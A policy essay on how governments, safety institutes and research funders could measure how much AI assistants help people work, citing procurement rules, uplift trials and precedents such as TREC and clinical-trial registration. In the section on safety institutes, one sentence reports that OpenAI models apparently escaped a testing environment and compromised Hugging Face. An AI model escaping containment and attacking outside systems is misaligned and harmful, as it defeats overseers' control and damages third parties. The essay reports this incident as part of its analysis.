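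Accessibility rules are closer to an assistive metric, since they concern what people can do with a product. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998, requires federal agencies to buy and use technology that people with disabilities can use. The rule led companies that sell to the government to consider accessibility, but after two decades compliance was still poor. In its assessment for 2023, GSA found that fewer than three in ten of agencies' most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully conformed. The rule achieves less because vendors usually report their own products' compliance, on a standard form, and agencies seldom check it.

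Electronic health records are the most worrying precedent. In 2009, Congress offered doctors and hospitals money to adopt certified record systems and use them in specified ways. A physician could receive up to $44,000 from Medicare. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared hospitals that qualified for the subsidies with those that did not. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the subsidies began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, it rose by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 points a year afterward. The subsidies therefore seem to have caused most of the acceleration among eligible hospitals.

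Doctors adopted electronic records, but many disliked them. Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 physicians, who spent 49% of their office day on records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients. Shanafelt and colleagues (2016) surveyed 6,375 physicians and found that those who used electronic records were less satisfied with the time they spent on clerical tasks and more likely to report burnout. Neither study shows what the same physicians would have experienced with paper. The government had paid for adoption and the use of particular functions, and it got both, but it had not paid for doctors to work faster or better.

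The certification rules also required vendors to test the usability of certain functions with users and report the results, with a recommended minimum of 15 participants. Ratwani and colleagues (2015) examined the reports of 41 vendors and found that 63% had used fewer than that. Only 22% had tested with at least 15 people who had a clinical background. All of these products had won certification anyway. An agency that scored uplift studies without reading them carefully could expect vendors to submit studies with similar shortcomings.

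### Limits on what a buyer can do

The first limit is that governments increasingly buy products already on sale. OMB's *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (M-26-12, 2026) requires agencies to prefer commercial products to the maximum extent practicable and to get a senior official's approval to buy anything else. OMB complains that more than two-thirds of federal contract spending in 2024 went on non-commercial products and services. An agency can still score commercial products on uplift, but it will find it harder to commission an assistant designed for its own caseworkers. It therefore has to choose among systems that companies built mainly for private customers, who spend far more.

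Some of those systems may fall outside the AI rules, because M-25-22 exempts common commercial products in which AI is only a small part. OMB gives the example of a word processor that suggests text and corrects grammar. A separately sold assistant like Copilot would probably count as AI, because AI is its main purpose. But if a vendor built the same features into its ordinary office software, an agency could buy them without testing them.

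Low prices have also weakened the government's influence over vendors. Through a programme called OneGov, GSA negotiated deals that gave agencies leading AI models for almost nothing. A company that earns almost nothing from a sale has little to lose by scoring badly, though it may care about what the sale leads to. The offers were due to expire at the end of September 2026, and GSA said some companies had agreed to extend them. If agencies begin paying full prices, evaluation factors will matter more to vendors.

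A losing bidder can file a bid protest with GAO, the congressional audit office, which has up to 100 days to decide. The agency usually can't go ahead with the contract in the meantime. GAO asks whether the agency followed the factors it announced and judged the bids reasonably. A loser could challenge an uplift study over who took part, which claims the agency sampled, how the reviewers marked them and whether a 4-point gap could be due to chance. Fear of a protest could lead an official to use a published benchmark instead. But a randomised test that the agency described in advance may well be easier to defend than a panel's impressions of a demonstration, which agencies already rely on.

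Few purchasing offices employ anyone who could run such a test, which requires both statisticians and people who understand the work. The cost makes sense only for large contracts. Suppose a tool for 20,000 employees saves each of them one more minute a day than its rival. Over 220 working days at $50 an hour, that is worth about $3.7 million a year, which would cover the $3.3 million study of five bids described earlier. With 1,000 employees, the same minute is worth about $180,000, so small agencies would depend on GSA, or on one another, for results. These sums assume that people put the spare minute to good use, which the Department for Business and Trade could not confirm.

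Pressure to adopt AI quickly is a further obstacle. The White House (2025) presented OMB's AI policies as a way to remove the bureaucracy and outdated procurement that it blamed for slow adoption. An official under such pressure will not welcome a trial lasting several months.

Governments also buy according to political criteria. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from its clause after companies and civil-society groups objected, but it kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording was better balanced than the drafts but said it still left officials some room to coerce vendors. Such a vague criterion could outweigh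 a carefully measured uplift score, and a losing bidder would struggle to prove that it had.

The government can also exclude a bidder for political reasons. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* reports that in early 2026 the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude during a dispute between the company and the Department of War over restrictions on Claude's use, and that GSA ended the company's OneGov agreement. By September, FedScoop had reported that a judge ruled the attempts to punish and ban the company unlawful. No measure of how well Claude helped federal employees would have settled the dispute, whatever its merits. Vendors who think they could lose government business for political reasons will spend less on earning a good uplift score.

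## AI safety institutes and national measurement laboratories

Few purchasing offices can run a randomised trial, but several governments employ people who test AI full-time. Britain has UK AISI, and the United States has CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national measurement laboratory. UK AISI has run or commissioned trials that compare people with and without AI, and NIST has had people try out AI applications. But most of these bodies' tests measure how models perform without a human user.

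An executive order of September 29, 2026 adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its work appeared under the older name.

### What the institutes test

In a March briefing for its outside advisers, NIST (2026) listed four kinds of CAISI evaluation. Automated tests cover software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics. National security evaluations cover cyber, chemical and biological abilities that people could use for good or harm. CAISI also quickly assesses new Chinese models and tests how easily an attacker can take control of an AI agent. The list includes no measure of how well people work with a model.

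UK AISI's public results have a similar emphasis. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which draws on two years of testing. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and the length of some cyber tasks they could do without human direction was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported faster progress. The Trends Report does include one finding about assistance: AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

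This emphasis follows from the institutes' mandates, which are largely to warn governments about dangerous abilities, preferably before a model's release. They may have only a short time with an unreleased model, and can't hand it to hundreds of strangers. Sometimes a solo score is also the measure they need. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a testing environment in 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A study of how much AI helps a human attacker would not have measured that danger.

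Some tests that sound like measures of uplift measure only how well a model does alone. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. But the published results are the scores of about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. A model's accuracy limits how much correct advice it can give, but measuring uplift would require a trial with novices, because a novice might misunderstand that advice or ask the wrong question.

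### Guidance for automated tests

The institutes also write guidance for other testers, mostly on tests that don't involve people. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says such tests can't meet every objective but are useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. CAISI expected to produce guidelines on other kinds of evaluation later.

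Comments on the draft closed on March 31. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by late November 2026, and an international guide from July still cites the draft.

Researchers at Princeton University recommended in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that testers state whether their claims apply to a system that helps a person or one that acts alone. They argue that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to help a person but not to work unsupervised. This change would help buyers of assistive systems.

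The distinction is useful, but it depends on the person catching the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its wrong answers but wrongly overrules 5% of its right ones. The team is then right 90.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5), which is hardly better than the agent alone. With a less careful reviewer, the team would do worse than the agent. Labeling an agent "for augmentation" therefore can't replace testing it with people.

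The July guide, *Best Practice* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, and its earlier name described it as a network of AI safety institutes. The guide covers automated evaluations because new testers will probably run those first. It excludes human uplift studies and refers readers to guidance from RAND, a non-profit research organisation.

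The network also warns that a decision to automate can push testers toward whatever a machine can score easily. This has happened to assistive metrics. The institutes started with the tests that were easiest to run, so other evaluators will learn those tests first. Members may cover uplift studies in a later publication.

NIST's new testing programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), is also automated. It began in July 2026, and NIST keeps the test data secret so that developers cannot train on it. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. Researchers and other experts can contribute data and tasks, and NIST tells them how leading models perform. Developers can submit models and see how they compare with rivals on the same measures. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation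 Program* quotes NIST's promise of "common data, metrics, and scoring".

PYMNTS reports that AITE is voluntary, will expand in four phases and implies no government endorsement of any product. NIST warns that early results cover too few tasks to predict general performance. Even so, AITE could help produce assistive metrics. Once it accepts text tasks, a benefits agency could contribute closed case files, and NIST could score how well each model decides them alone. If NIST also recruited caseworkers to decide some of the same cases with and without the models, it could calculate uplift and synergy. The cases would be harder to keep secret because the caseworkers would see them, so NIST would need a new set for each round.

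NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, with attention to real-world outcomes. An agency could choose to make uplift one of those goals, but the framework does not require it.

On November 24, 2026, CAISI went further and asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" means super intelligence, gives February 22 as the deadline. In security work, "uplift" often means help to an attacker. But an agency that scored bids on uplift could defend its method more easily in a bid protest if it followed published federal guidance.

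### UK AISI's trial of workplace tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute has already measured how much AI helps people with ordinary work. The research arm of a new government unit on AI and jobs is based at the institute, and the institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot by that research arm.

The researchers began with O*NET, a US government catalogue that breaks occupations into activities. It sorts the most general activities into four groups, and from each group the researchers chose the activity that appears in the most occupations. For each activity, they designed a task that needed no specialist knowledge. They recruited 500 people online and randomly gave some access to a leading language model from early 2025. Everyone received a short tutorial.

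AI graders scored the work against a rubric for each task. Human graders also scored a sample, and agreed strongly with the AI graders except on the planning task, where agreement was slightly weaker. The researchers measured quality, time and points per minute (the score divided by the time). The table shows the statistically significant differences between people with AI and people without it.

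| Task | Quality | Time | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | – | – |
| Drafting technical specifications | +23% | – | – |
| Organising and planning work | – | – | – |
| Interpreting information for others | – | −42% | +102% |
| All four together | +25% | – | +61% |

The institute treats these results as preliminary because the sample was small. If each person did one task, each task had about 62 people per group, enough to reliably detect only effects of half a standard deviation or more. The lack of a significant effect on planning is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help with it. The institute suggests that AI is worse at open-ended work. That may be true, but the graders also agreed least on the planning task, and noisy scores make an effect harder to find.

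Rewarding points per minute is risky. Someone who earns 5 points in one minute and stops would look more than twice as productive as someone who earns 20 points in 10 minutes. If contracts depended on this measure, vendors would have a reason to encourage users to submit poor work quickly. A minimum quality score would prevent the worst cases.

The institute plans to cover more activities and to test AI agents on the same tasks, with minimal human input, to learn which jobs AI could automate. With scores for people alone, people with AI, and AI alone, it could also calculate synergy if it used the same model in both AI tests. Few public bodies have all three scores for ordinary office work.

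The design is also much cheaper than a trial of specialists. The earlier estimate of $3.3 million for comparing five products assumed 3,300 participants at $1,000 each. If online participants doing a general task cost $50 each, the same number would cost about $165,000. The results would apply only to work that almost anyone can do, so a hospital or a court would still need a trial of specialists.

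### The RAND trial and NIST's field tests

UK AISI also commissioned a trial to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND gave 157 participants cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to leading AI models and half did not.

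The trial generally found no statistically significant uplift in completing a whole operation. Novices seemed to gain more than technically trained participants, mostly in the early steps, but the evidence for this was limited. With about 78 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, and splitting the groups by skill made each comparison less sensitive. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a moderate effect, especially with newer models.

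Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers standardise uplift benchmarks for cyber operations, and that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models provide. The reporting requirement would be a form of disclosure, the mildest form of adoption described earlier. Their proposal addresses misuse, but a regulator could ask developers to include helpful uplift in the same report.

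NIST's human tests come from a different programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In its pilot, five organisations submitted seven applications built on language models. NIST (2025) describes three scenarios: learning about a television series without spoilers, planning a meal that fits a diet, and planning a trip. These are harmless stand-ins for more serious problems, with a leaked plot twist, for example, representing leaked private information.

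NIST tested the applications at three levels. It sent them fixed prompts, asked people to try to break the applications' rules (red teaming), and asked other people to use the applications as they normally would, which it called field testing. Participants filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators labelled the conversations. NIST combined the answers and labels into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published three examples.

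| Application and scenario | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The overall score in each example equals the worst of the three levels, and each level was the worst for one application. Fixed prompts alone would have made Application B look much better than field testing did, and Application C much worse. Some of the difference may come from the choice of prompts, since the meal-planning prompts included a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". Still, the pilot suggests that ordinary use can reveal something that a fixed list of prompts doesn't.

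ARIA did not measure uplift, because it had no group of people without AI. Its field testers rated statements, such as one about whether they had found information quickly with the application. Their answers are opinions, like the time savings that British civil servants reported for Copilot. NIST could make the scenario assistive with a small change. It could give half the testers an ordinary search engine, ask everyone for a meal plan within a set time, and have someone who didn't know which tool each tester had used check the plans against the diet. NIST already has part of the staff and procedure for this, because ARIA combines expert annotation with testers' feedback, as a NIST official describes in GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

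### From misuse to useful help

The same kind of trial that measures how much AI helps an attacker can also measure how much it helps a nurse or an accountant. UK AISI's two trials show that one institute can do both. But the two purposes differ in ways that affect the trial's design.

A security tester usually wants to know the most harm a model could do. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A buyer needs results for the product as sold, with its ordinary settings and refusals. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI had a request refused at least once, and many had to ask several more times. Such refusals are a sign to a security institute that the safeguards work, but they would lower the product's uplift for a company's security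 team trying to fix its own systems.

Developers would also like misuse uplift to look small and useful uplift to look large. If less experienced people gain more from AI, a developer would want experienced participants in a misuse trial and inexperienced ones in a workplace trial, so the institute should choose the participants in both.

Precision is a bigger difficulty. To decide whether a model is dangerous, an institute may only need to know whether uplift is large. But a buyer choosing between similar products needs a trial with hundreds of people per product. An institute whose largest trials have a few hundred participants would have to run much larger ones.

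Mandates may be the easiest part to change. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, already calls for NIST to help measure "how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks" in fields such as healthcare and agriculture. According to NIST, by March 2026 it was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity, and was about to hold online discussions of what stops hospitals, schools and banks from adopting AI. Progress has been slow, but starting this work does not seem to require a new law.

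*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by CAISI researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists open questions, including how to measure AI-driven productivity in different fields and how to choose baselines for comparing AI with people assisted by AI. Its question about uplift in downstream outcomes uses biological laboratory work as the example, which again reflects the security mandate.

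Staff would be harder to find. UK AISI got help with its workplace pilot from an institute on the future of work, education specialists, a recruitment platform and several consultancies, and it paid RAND for the cyber trial. Contracting out is a reasonable way to start, but an institute that published results twice a year would want a permanent team and a standing panel of participants to keep its method consistent between rounds.

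### Face recognition: a ranking that buyers use

NIST has run a public ranking of face-recognition software that buyers take seriously. It has tested this software since the 1990s, and since 2017 developers have been able to submit new versions on a rolling basis. A developer sends NIST its software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developer has never seen, then publishes the error rates under the developer's name. Participation is voluntary, but vendors take part, and those that rank well advertise it.

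Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), of NIST, tested 127 face recognition algorithms from 39 developers. The best algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a large database, compared with about 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. NIST attributed the improvement to a new kind of neural network, which developers would probably have adopted without NIST's tests. The tests showed buyers which developers had adopted it successfully, but it is unclear how much the tests sped up the change.

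Some buyers must use the results. A 2022 Virginia law lets local police use face-recognition software only if it has found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test and performs about equally well across demographic groups. The legislature could set the second condition once NIST had measured such differences. In 2019, NIST reported that many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

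The ranking is still an autonomy benchmark. In police work, the software usually returns a list of possible matches, and an examiner decides whether any of them is the right person. A program could produce slightly better lists without making the examiner more accurate, for instance if it fills the lists with people who look alike.

In a NIST study, Phillips and colleagues (2018) asked 184 people, including 57 professional face examiners, whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm gave more accurate results than averaging two examiners' ratings. The result is promising, but the examiners never saw the algorithm's answers, so the study does not show whether seeing them would have helped or misled the examiners.

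After the study, NIST's regular ranking still did not compare teams of examiners and algorithms. NIST can run a new algorithm on millions of photographs without involving examiners, but professional examiners are scarce, and testing every submission with them would be slow. NIST could instead test a few leading products with examiners each year and publish those results beside the main table.

### TREC and its human searchers

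NIST once tried to make people a regular part of a major technical evaluation, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), but the version without people prevailed. NIST started TREC in 1992 with the US defence research agency DARPA to improve software for searching large collections of documents.

In the standard TREC test, NIST gives every team the same documents and the same topics to search for. Each team's software returns a ranked list of documents for each topic. NIST combines the top results from all the teams, and its assessors judge which documents are relevant. NIST uses these judgements to score that year's systems, and anyone can reuse them to score a new system in minutes.

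NIST reports that search systems became about twice as effective in TREC's first six years. Rowe and colleagues (2010), of the research organisation RTI International, estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners invested returned between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits to researchers. They also credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. These estimates rely heavily on researchers' opinions of what TREC was worth to them, so the true return could be quite different. But the shared test collections clearly saved many groups from building their own.

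From 1994 until the early 2000s, TREC also had an interactive track, in which people searched with the systems. Its most ambitious experiment was in 1997, when nine research groups compared twelve systems on 210,158 newspaper articles (Lagergren and Over, 1998). People at each site used their own group's system and a control system that was the same at every site, so the researchers could separate the effect of a system from the effect of a site having unusually good searchers.

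The largest differences were between search topics. The analysis found that the systems differed overall, but found no significant difference between any two of them. Despite considerable effort, the groups couldn't say which system was better. In later years, the track stopped trying to compare systems across sites.

The track did produce an important finding, by Hersh and colleagues (2000). They chose a way of ranking documents that did much better than a baseline in the standard test, an autonomy benchmark, and then tested both with real searchers. The searchers did not do significantly better with the higher-scoring method. People can compensate for a weaker search engine, for example by reading further down the list or trying another query.

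The standard test remained dominant over the interactive track for at least three reasons. Its relevance judgements can be reused indefinitely, whereas each new interactive system needs new sessions with people. It is also cheaper, so researchers can afford to rank systems with it. Finally, most participants were researchers who wanted quick feedback on an algorithm, and no buyer had promised to choose a product based on the interactive results.

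Search companies later measured how people behaved by showing different versions to live users. They had enough users to detect even small differences. But they kept most of the results to themselves, so customers and rivals couldn't compare products. Something similar could happen with AI assistants, whose developers can watch millions of people use them.

A federal court did take notice of one later TREC experiment with people. Lawyers in American lawsuits must often find relevant documents among hundreds of thousands, and TREC's legal track tested teams of people and software on this work. Grossman and Cormack (2011) used its 2009 data to compare two successful teams with lawyers and law students who read every document. The teams using software did better overall, although their members had to read only about 2% of the documents. In 2012, federal judge Andrew Peck cited the article when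 he approved computer-assisted review in a lawsuit.

The evidence was imperfect because Cormack had worked on one of the two teams. But a judge had to decide whether lawyers could use the technique, and he could answer that question from the comparison. The interactive track in the 1990s never had anyone who needed its results to make a decision. Before starting an assistive benchmark, an institute should therefore find a user for the results, such as a purchasing agency that agrees to make them an evaluation factor.

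### Access, money and publication

Institutes depend on developers for early access. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release, and Edwards reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. NIST says its agreements with leading developers include confidential sharing of results. Such terms make it safer for developers to reveal weaknesses, but the public may never see the results. An institute that published an embarrassing comparison might also find it harder to get early access to the next model.

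This is less of a problem for assistive metrics, because buyers mainly care about products on sale, which an institute can buy like any other customer. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results, but a government contract could lift that restriction and keep the version fixed. CAISI's agreement to help with federal buying may therefore be more useful here than its access to unreleased models.

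Money limits what CAISI can do. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. One comparison of five products with specialist participants would cost $3.3 million, a third of CAISI's annual budget but about 4% of UK AISI's. CAISI could afford several trials of general office tasks, or purchasing agencies could pay for the specialist trials.

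CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, though it still issues draft guidance. Congress had been asking since August why CAISI's reports on AI systems were no longer public. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this arrangement could bring more attention and money. Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry.

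A ranking is especially vulnerable to political control. Vendors accept NIST's face-recognition results partly because they believe everyone gets the same test. If they suspected that officials might hold back a favoured company's bad score, they would have less reason to improve their own scores.

Congress could reduce this risk by requiring CAISI to publish results for released products on a fixed schedule. Developers could have a few weeks to point out factual errors, but no power to block publication. The institute could keep its security findings confidential and still publish how much each product helps people write a report or check a claim.

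It would also have to name the products. UK AISI described the model in its workplace trial only as a leading language model released in early 2025. That is enough for a study of the labour market, but it doesn't help buyers choose a product or give developers a reason to build a better assistant.

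## Research funders' grant conditions

UK AISI also funds outside researchers, which gives it another way to make a measure count. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, opened in July 2025 with over £15 million and drew more than 800 applications. In February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced 60 winners and £27 million in total funding, an average of about £450,000 each. The fund's published criteria don't mention assistive metrics, but its procedure shows where a funder could require them.

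### Where a funder can set terms

The text of a call for proposals influences what researchers propose and who applies. UK AISI's grant winners come from fields including mathematics and cognitive science. Two of them, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, will apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI. A call on AI assistance could similarly attract psychologists and medical statisticians, who already know how to run trials with people.

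Eligibility rules are stricter than scoring criteria because they exclude proposals before anyone scores them. According to AISI's *How to apply*, teams anywhere in the world can apply if their research contributes to AI alignment or control. A funder that cared about assistance could reject any proposal to help people with AI unless it included a comparison with people working without AI.

UK AISI scores proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. A measurement criterion would work like an evaluation factor in procurement, in that the other criteria could outweigh it. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks refining their proposals with a sponsor, which is a good time to add a control group because the budget is still open.

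The funding agreement binds grant winners, and UK AISI's is a standard one that they can't negotiate. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after receiving milestone reports, so it could withhold payment from a team that skipped a promised comparison. A funder has less control over the final report, because by then it has paid for nearly all the work. It can still refuse to renew the grant or to fund the same team again.

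A funder can also supply resources that a single project couldn't afford. When the fund opened, the UK government announced up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. A fund for assistive metrics could supply trial participants in the same way.

Some of the fund's backers sell AI. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft and Anthropic also take part. Each backer may score applications by its own criteria and issue its own terms, so a condition covering every grant would need every backer's agreement.

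### A model condition

A funder could write a condition like this:

> A project that claims its AI system helps people do a task must report average scores on that task, with margins of error, for people without the system, the system alone, and people with the system. The project must decide at random which participants use the system. Before recruiting anyone, it must publicly register the task, the scoring method, the number of participants and the comparison that will decide whether the claim holds. It must publish all three scores within a year of the last session, whatever the results. The funder will pay the last 10% of the grant after publication.

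The three scores give both uplift and synergy. Some systems, such as a program that only advises a surgeon, can't do the task alone. In that case, the project should say so and leave out the score for the system alone.

Researchers could avoid the condition by no longer claiming that their system helps people, which would be an improvement if they had no evidence for the claim. But the funder should apply the condition to claims in the application as well as the final report, so that a team can't win a grant by promising to help nurses and then drop the promise when the trial looks expensive.

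The comparison has to fit the grant's budget. By the earlier estimate, detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes 128 people and costs $128,000. That is roughly a fifth of the average Alignment Project grant and more than the smallest, which was £50,000. A funder that imposed the condition without adding money would get many trials too small to detect an effect. It could exempt small grants or, for general tasks, let projects recruit online, where the same trial would cost $6,400 at $50 a person.

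### Trial registration

Medical researchers already work under a registration rule. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000. Researchers use it to declare a trial's primary outcome, the result they will use to judge the treatment.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US public funder. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, while all of the later ones had.

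| Effect on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

The likely reason is that researchers could no longer measure many outcomes and present the best one as the trial's purpose. Twelve of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 could have claimed success, close to the earlier proportion.

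Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change. Every trial in the later group was registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have contributed. Routine care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after), so a shift from placebos to effective drugs as the comparison probably doesn't explain the results.

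The list of trials also shows that 18 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before 2000. The researchers on those trials registered partway through, so they committed themselves before publishing but after starting. The AI condition above is stricter because it requires registration before recruitment.

Trials of AI assistance give researchers many outcomes to choose from. UK AISI's workplace pilot, for example, had twelve results from its four tasks. If AI had no effect and the twelve results were independent, the chance of at least one significant result in the AI's favour would still be 26%.

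Many researchers don't comply fully with the reporting rules. US law requires those running certain trials to submit results to the registry within a year of completion. FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under this rule, and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the most recent formal noncompliance letters went to two companies in October.

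Funders haven't enforced their own rules strictly either. Since 2017, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has made registration and reporting a condition of its grants for clinical trials. In 2022, the health department's inspector general checked 72 NIH-funded trials and found that about half had not met the reporting requirements. NIH had still given new funding to some of the researchers responsible.

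Even a poorly enforced rule seems to help. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 46% of 1,091 trials had posted summary results. In another study, which looked at trials covered by a US mandate, the figure was 77%. The two groups contain different kinds of trials, so the mandate may not explain the whole gap.

The law exempts studies of behavioural interventions, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains. The law therefore wouldn't cover most trials of AI for office workers, so a funder would have to write the duty into its grants.

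### The broader-impacts criterion

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) uses a softer condition. It judges proposals on intellectual merit and on broader impacts, meaning benefits beyond advancing knowledge. According to Richards's *Merit Review Under Review*, applicants describe the benefits they expect and what their earlier work achieved. In 1997, NSF adopted examples of what could count as broader impacts, including benefits to society and the promotion of teaching.

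The National Science Board (2025), which set these criteria, surveyed NSF's staff about them. Of those who responded, 61% gave more weight to intellectual merit, 34% weighted the two equally and 5% gave more weight to broader impacts. Almost all (96%) thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% thought so about broader impacts.

If a funder asked applicants to explain how their AI would support people, almost any well-written answer would meet this vague criterion, and reviewers would have no common scale for comparing the answers. A funder that required three scores would at least get results that could reflect poorly on the applicant.

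The board proposed sharper definitions and a new name, "Societal Benefits". NSF was still using the old criteria in March 2026, according to FABBS's *National Science Board Convenes* (2026). AERA's *President Trump Dismisses Members of the National Science Board* (2026) reports that the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the board on April 24. The administration had also proposed cutting NSF's budget by 55%. Also in April, NSF closed its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to *Cutting Science Out*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. The directorate would have been a natural funder of research on how people work with AI.

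### ASIST

DARPA, the US defence research agency, built the comparison into its Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme, which paid several research groups to build AI advisors for human teams. The groups had to test their advisors in shared experiments, so they couldn't each choose a convenient task.

The experiments took place in versions of the video game Minecraft. In Study 3, teams of three players searched for and rescued victims. A medic treated them, a transporter moved them and an engineer cleared obstacles. *TRIBE* (2026), which analyses the players' conversations, describes two 17-minute trials per team after training, with a score based on the number of rescues. Some teams had no advisor, some had a human advisor and the rest had one of six AI advisors, according to *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind*. The researchers registered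 the experiment in advance and published the data.

This design can measure uplift but not synergy, because an advisor can't rescue anyone by itself. Adding a human advisor is useful because it shows whether an AI's advice is better than a person's.

ASIST also measured how the teams worked. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025) describes questionnaires on players' traits, such as anxiety, and a running measure of team effectiveness during each trial. A buyer who saw only the number of rescues couldn't tell whether an advisor had improved coordination or the team had found the victims quickly.

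In an early result, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that ASIST's AI agents were better than human observers at working out what training a player had received and predicting which type of victim the player would rescue next. An advisor needs that kind of understanding, but the comparison didn't test whether the agents helped players.

Researchers have since used the Study 3 data mostly to study the teams. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* concludes that a team's traits affect how it sees and uses an AI advisor, and that stronger teams are more likely to see one positively. If so, an average uplift could hide large differences between teams. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* combined the six AI advisors into one group, and *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* left the advisor data out. These choices suit the papers'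 questions, but a buyer can't learn from these two papers which advisor helped most. DARPA could have required the programme to publish a ranking of the advisors.

*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) used the same data to check whether teams of language models behave like human teams. Simulated users need this kind of check before anyone relies on them, and a public funder had already paid for the human data.

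### Who requires the comparison now

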